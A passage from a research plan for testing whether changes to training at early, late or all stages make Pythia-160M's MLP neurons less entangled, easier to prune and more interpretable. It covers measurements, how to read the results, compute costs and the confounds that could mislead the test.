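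The existing runs from van der Wal and colleagues can help with planning because they show how much these measures vary between ordinary seeds. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also uses variants of those runs that differ only in starting weights or only in data order. Comparing these would show which of the two matters more. One of the runs the paper examines failed to learn properly, so the test needs a rule set in advance for handling failed runs.

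### What to measure and how to read it

| Outcome | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Entanglement | WD and MD of the neurons in every MLP matrix, on the same texts |
| Pruning | Perplexity at several fixed sparsities, with Wanda and Whisper |
| Interpretability | Sparse-probe scores, and ratings by people who don't know which arm a neuron comes from |
| Grammar | BLiMP and TSE |
| General quality | Final loss on held-out text |

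The raters should see weak as well as strong activations, and some of the sparsities tested should be high enough to show a difference between the arms. Kong and colleagues found that at 50% sparsity on Llama 2 7B, adding Whisper's objective to ALPS hardly changed perplexity (5.89 with it and 5.88 without).

Comparing the arms would distinguish several explanations. Here "better" means easier to prune, or more interpretable, than the control at a similar loss:

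| Early arm | Late arm | Throughout arm | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Same | Better | The early period matters, and its effect lasts |
| Better | Better | Better | The change works at either time |
| Same | Same | Better | Ordinary training undoes the change |
| Same | Better | Better | The change has to come after the structure forms |
| Same | Same | Same | The change doesn't work, or the test is too small to detect it |

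Checkpoints from the early arm would help with the third case. If WD is low at step 5,000 but returns to normal by step 20,000, the entangled neurons have formed again.

A model could also become easier to prune for reasons unrelated to entanglement. One could check this by repeating the experiment of Sawmya and colleagues in each arm, once pruning only the 3% of neurons with the highest WD and once pruning only a random 3%. If the change works by reducing entanglement, the gap between the two results should shrink.

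### What it would cost

A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 160 million × 300 billion ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations

A full training run of Pythia-1.4B takes about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, roughly the same compute as nine runs of the small model.

| Plan | Full runs | Operations | Compared with one Pythia-1.4B run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three arms, three seeds | 9 | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 1.0 |
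| Four arms, three seeds | 12 | 3.5 × 10²¹ | 1.4 |
| Four arms and a perturbed run, three seeds | 15 | 4.3 × 10²¹ | 1.7 |
| Four arms, five seeds | 20 | 5.8 × 10²¹ | 2.3 |

On a GPU that sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, one small run would take about 400 hours, and twelve would take 4,800. The control and late arms are identical until step 25,000, and the early and throughout arms until step 5,000, so sharing those parts of the runs would save about 0.6 of a run across three seeds. If the budget covers only nine runs, the throughout arm is the easiest to drop, since the early arm's checkpoint at step 5,000 shows whether the change has any immediate effect.

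Stopping every run at 10 billion tokens would take a thirtieth of the compute. He et al. used runs of this length, with an even smaller model, to study the readout. But 10 billion tokens is about 4,770 steps, so the run would end before the early window closes. The early and throughout arms would be identical, and the late arm's intervention would never begin. Short runs are useful for choosing among candidate changes, but they can't show whether an effect lasts.

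### How the test could mislead

A change can lower WD simply by slowing learning. Neurons in an untrained model have almost Gaussian outputs, so a poorly trained model may look less entangled without any improvement in how it learns. Comparisons of WD therefore need to include the loss.

Unequal loss also makes pruning results hard to interpret. Suppose pruning raises the control's perplexity from 20 to 30 and the modified model's from 24 to 32. The modified model's perplexity rises less, but the control is still the better model after pruning.

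One solution is to compare the modified model with an earlier control checkpoint that has the same loss. But this checkpoint has seen less text, which can also affect pruning. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, pruned Pythia models of several sizes at different stages of training. The damage to mathematics and code depended on both model size and the number of training tokens, while question answering followed no such pattern. The test should therefore report one comparison at the same training step and another at the same loss, because a result that holds in both is more convincing.

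Entanglement could also move to another part of the network. Suppose a change reduces the number of neurons with a WD above 0.3 from 90 to 30 in the second block, but raises it from 400 to 460 across the other blocks. The total is still 490, but the change would look like a large success in a study of the second block alone. Studying a group of fixed size, such as the top 1% of neurons in each layer, could also hide the shift. The W_down matrices need checking too, because entanglement could move there.

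A positive result in Pythia-160M might also depend on the model's size or its ungated MLP block. Since gating removed most of the benefit of slower attention learning, the next test should use a model with gated MLP blocks, such as a small OLMo model.
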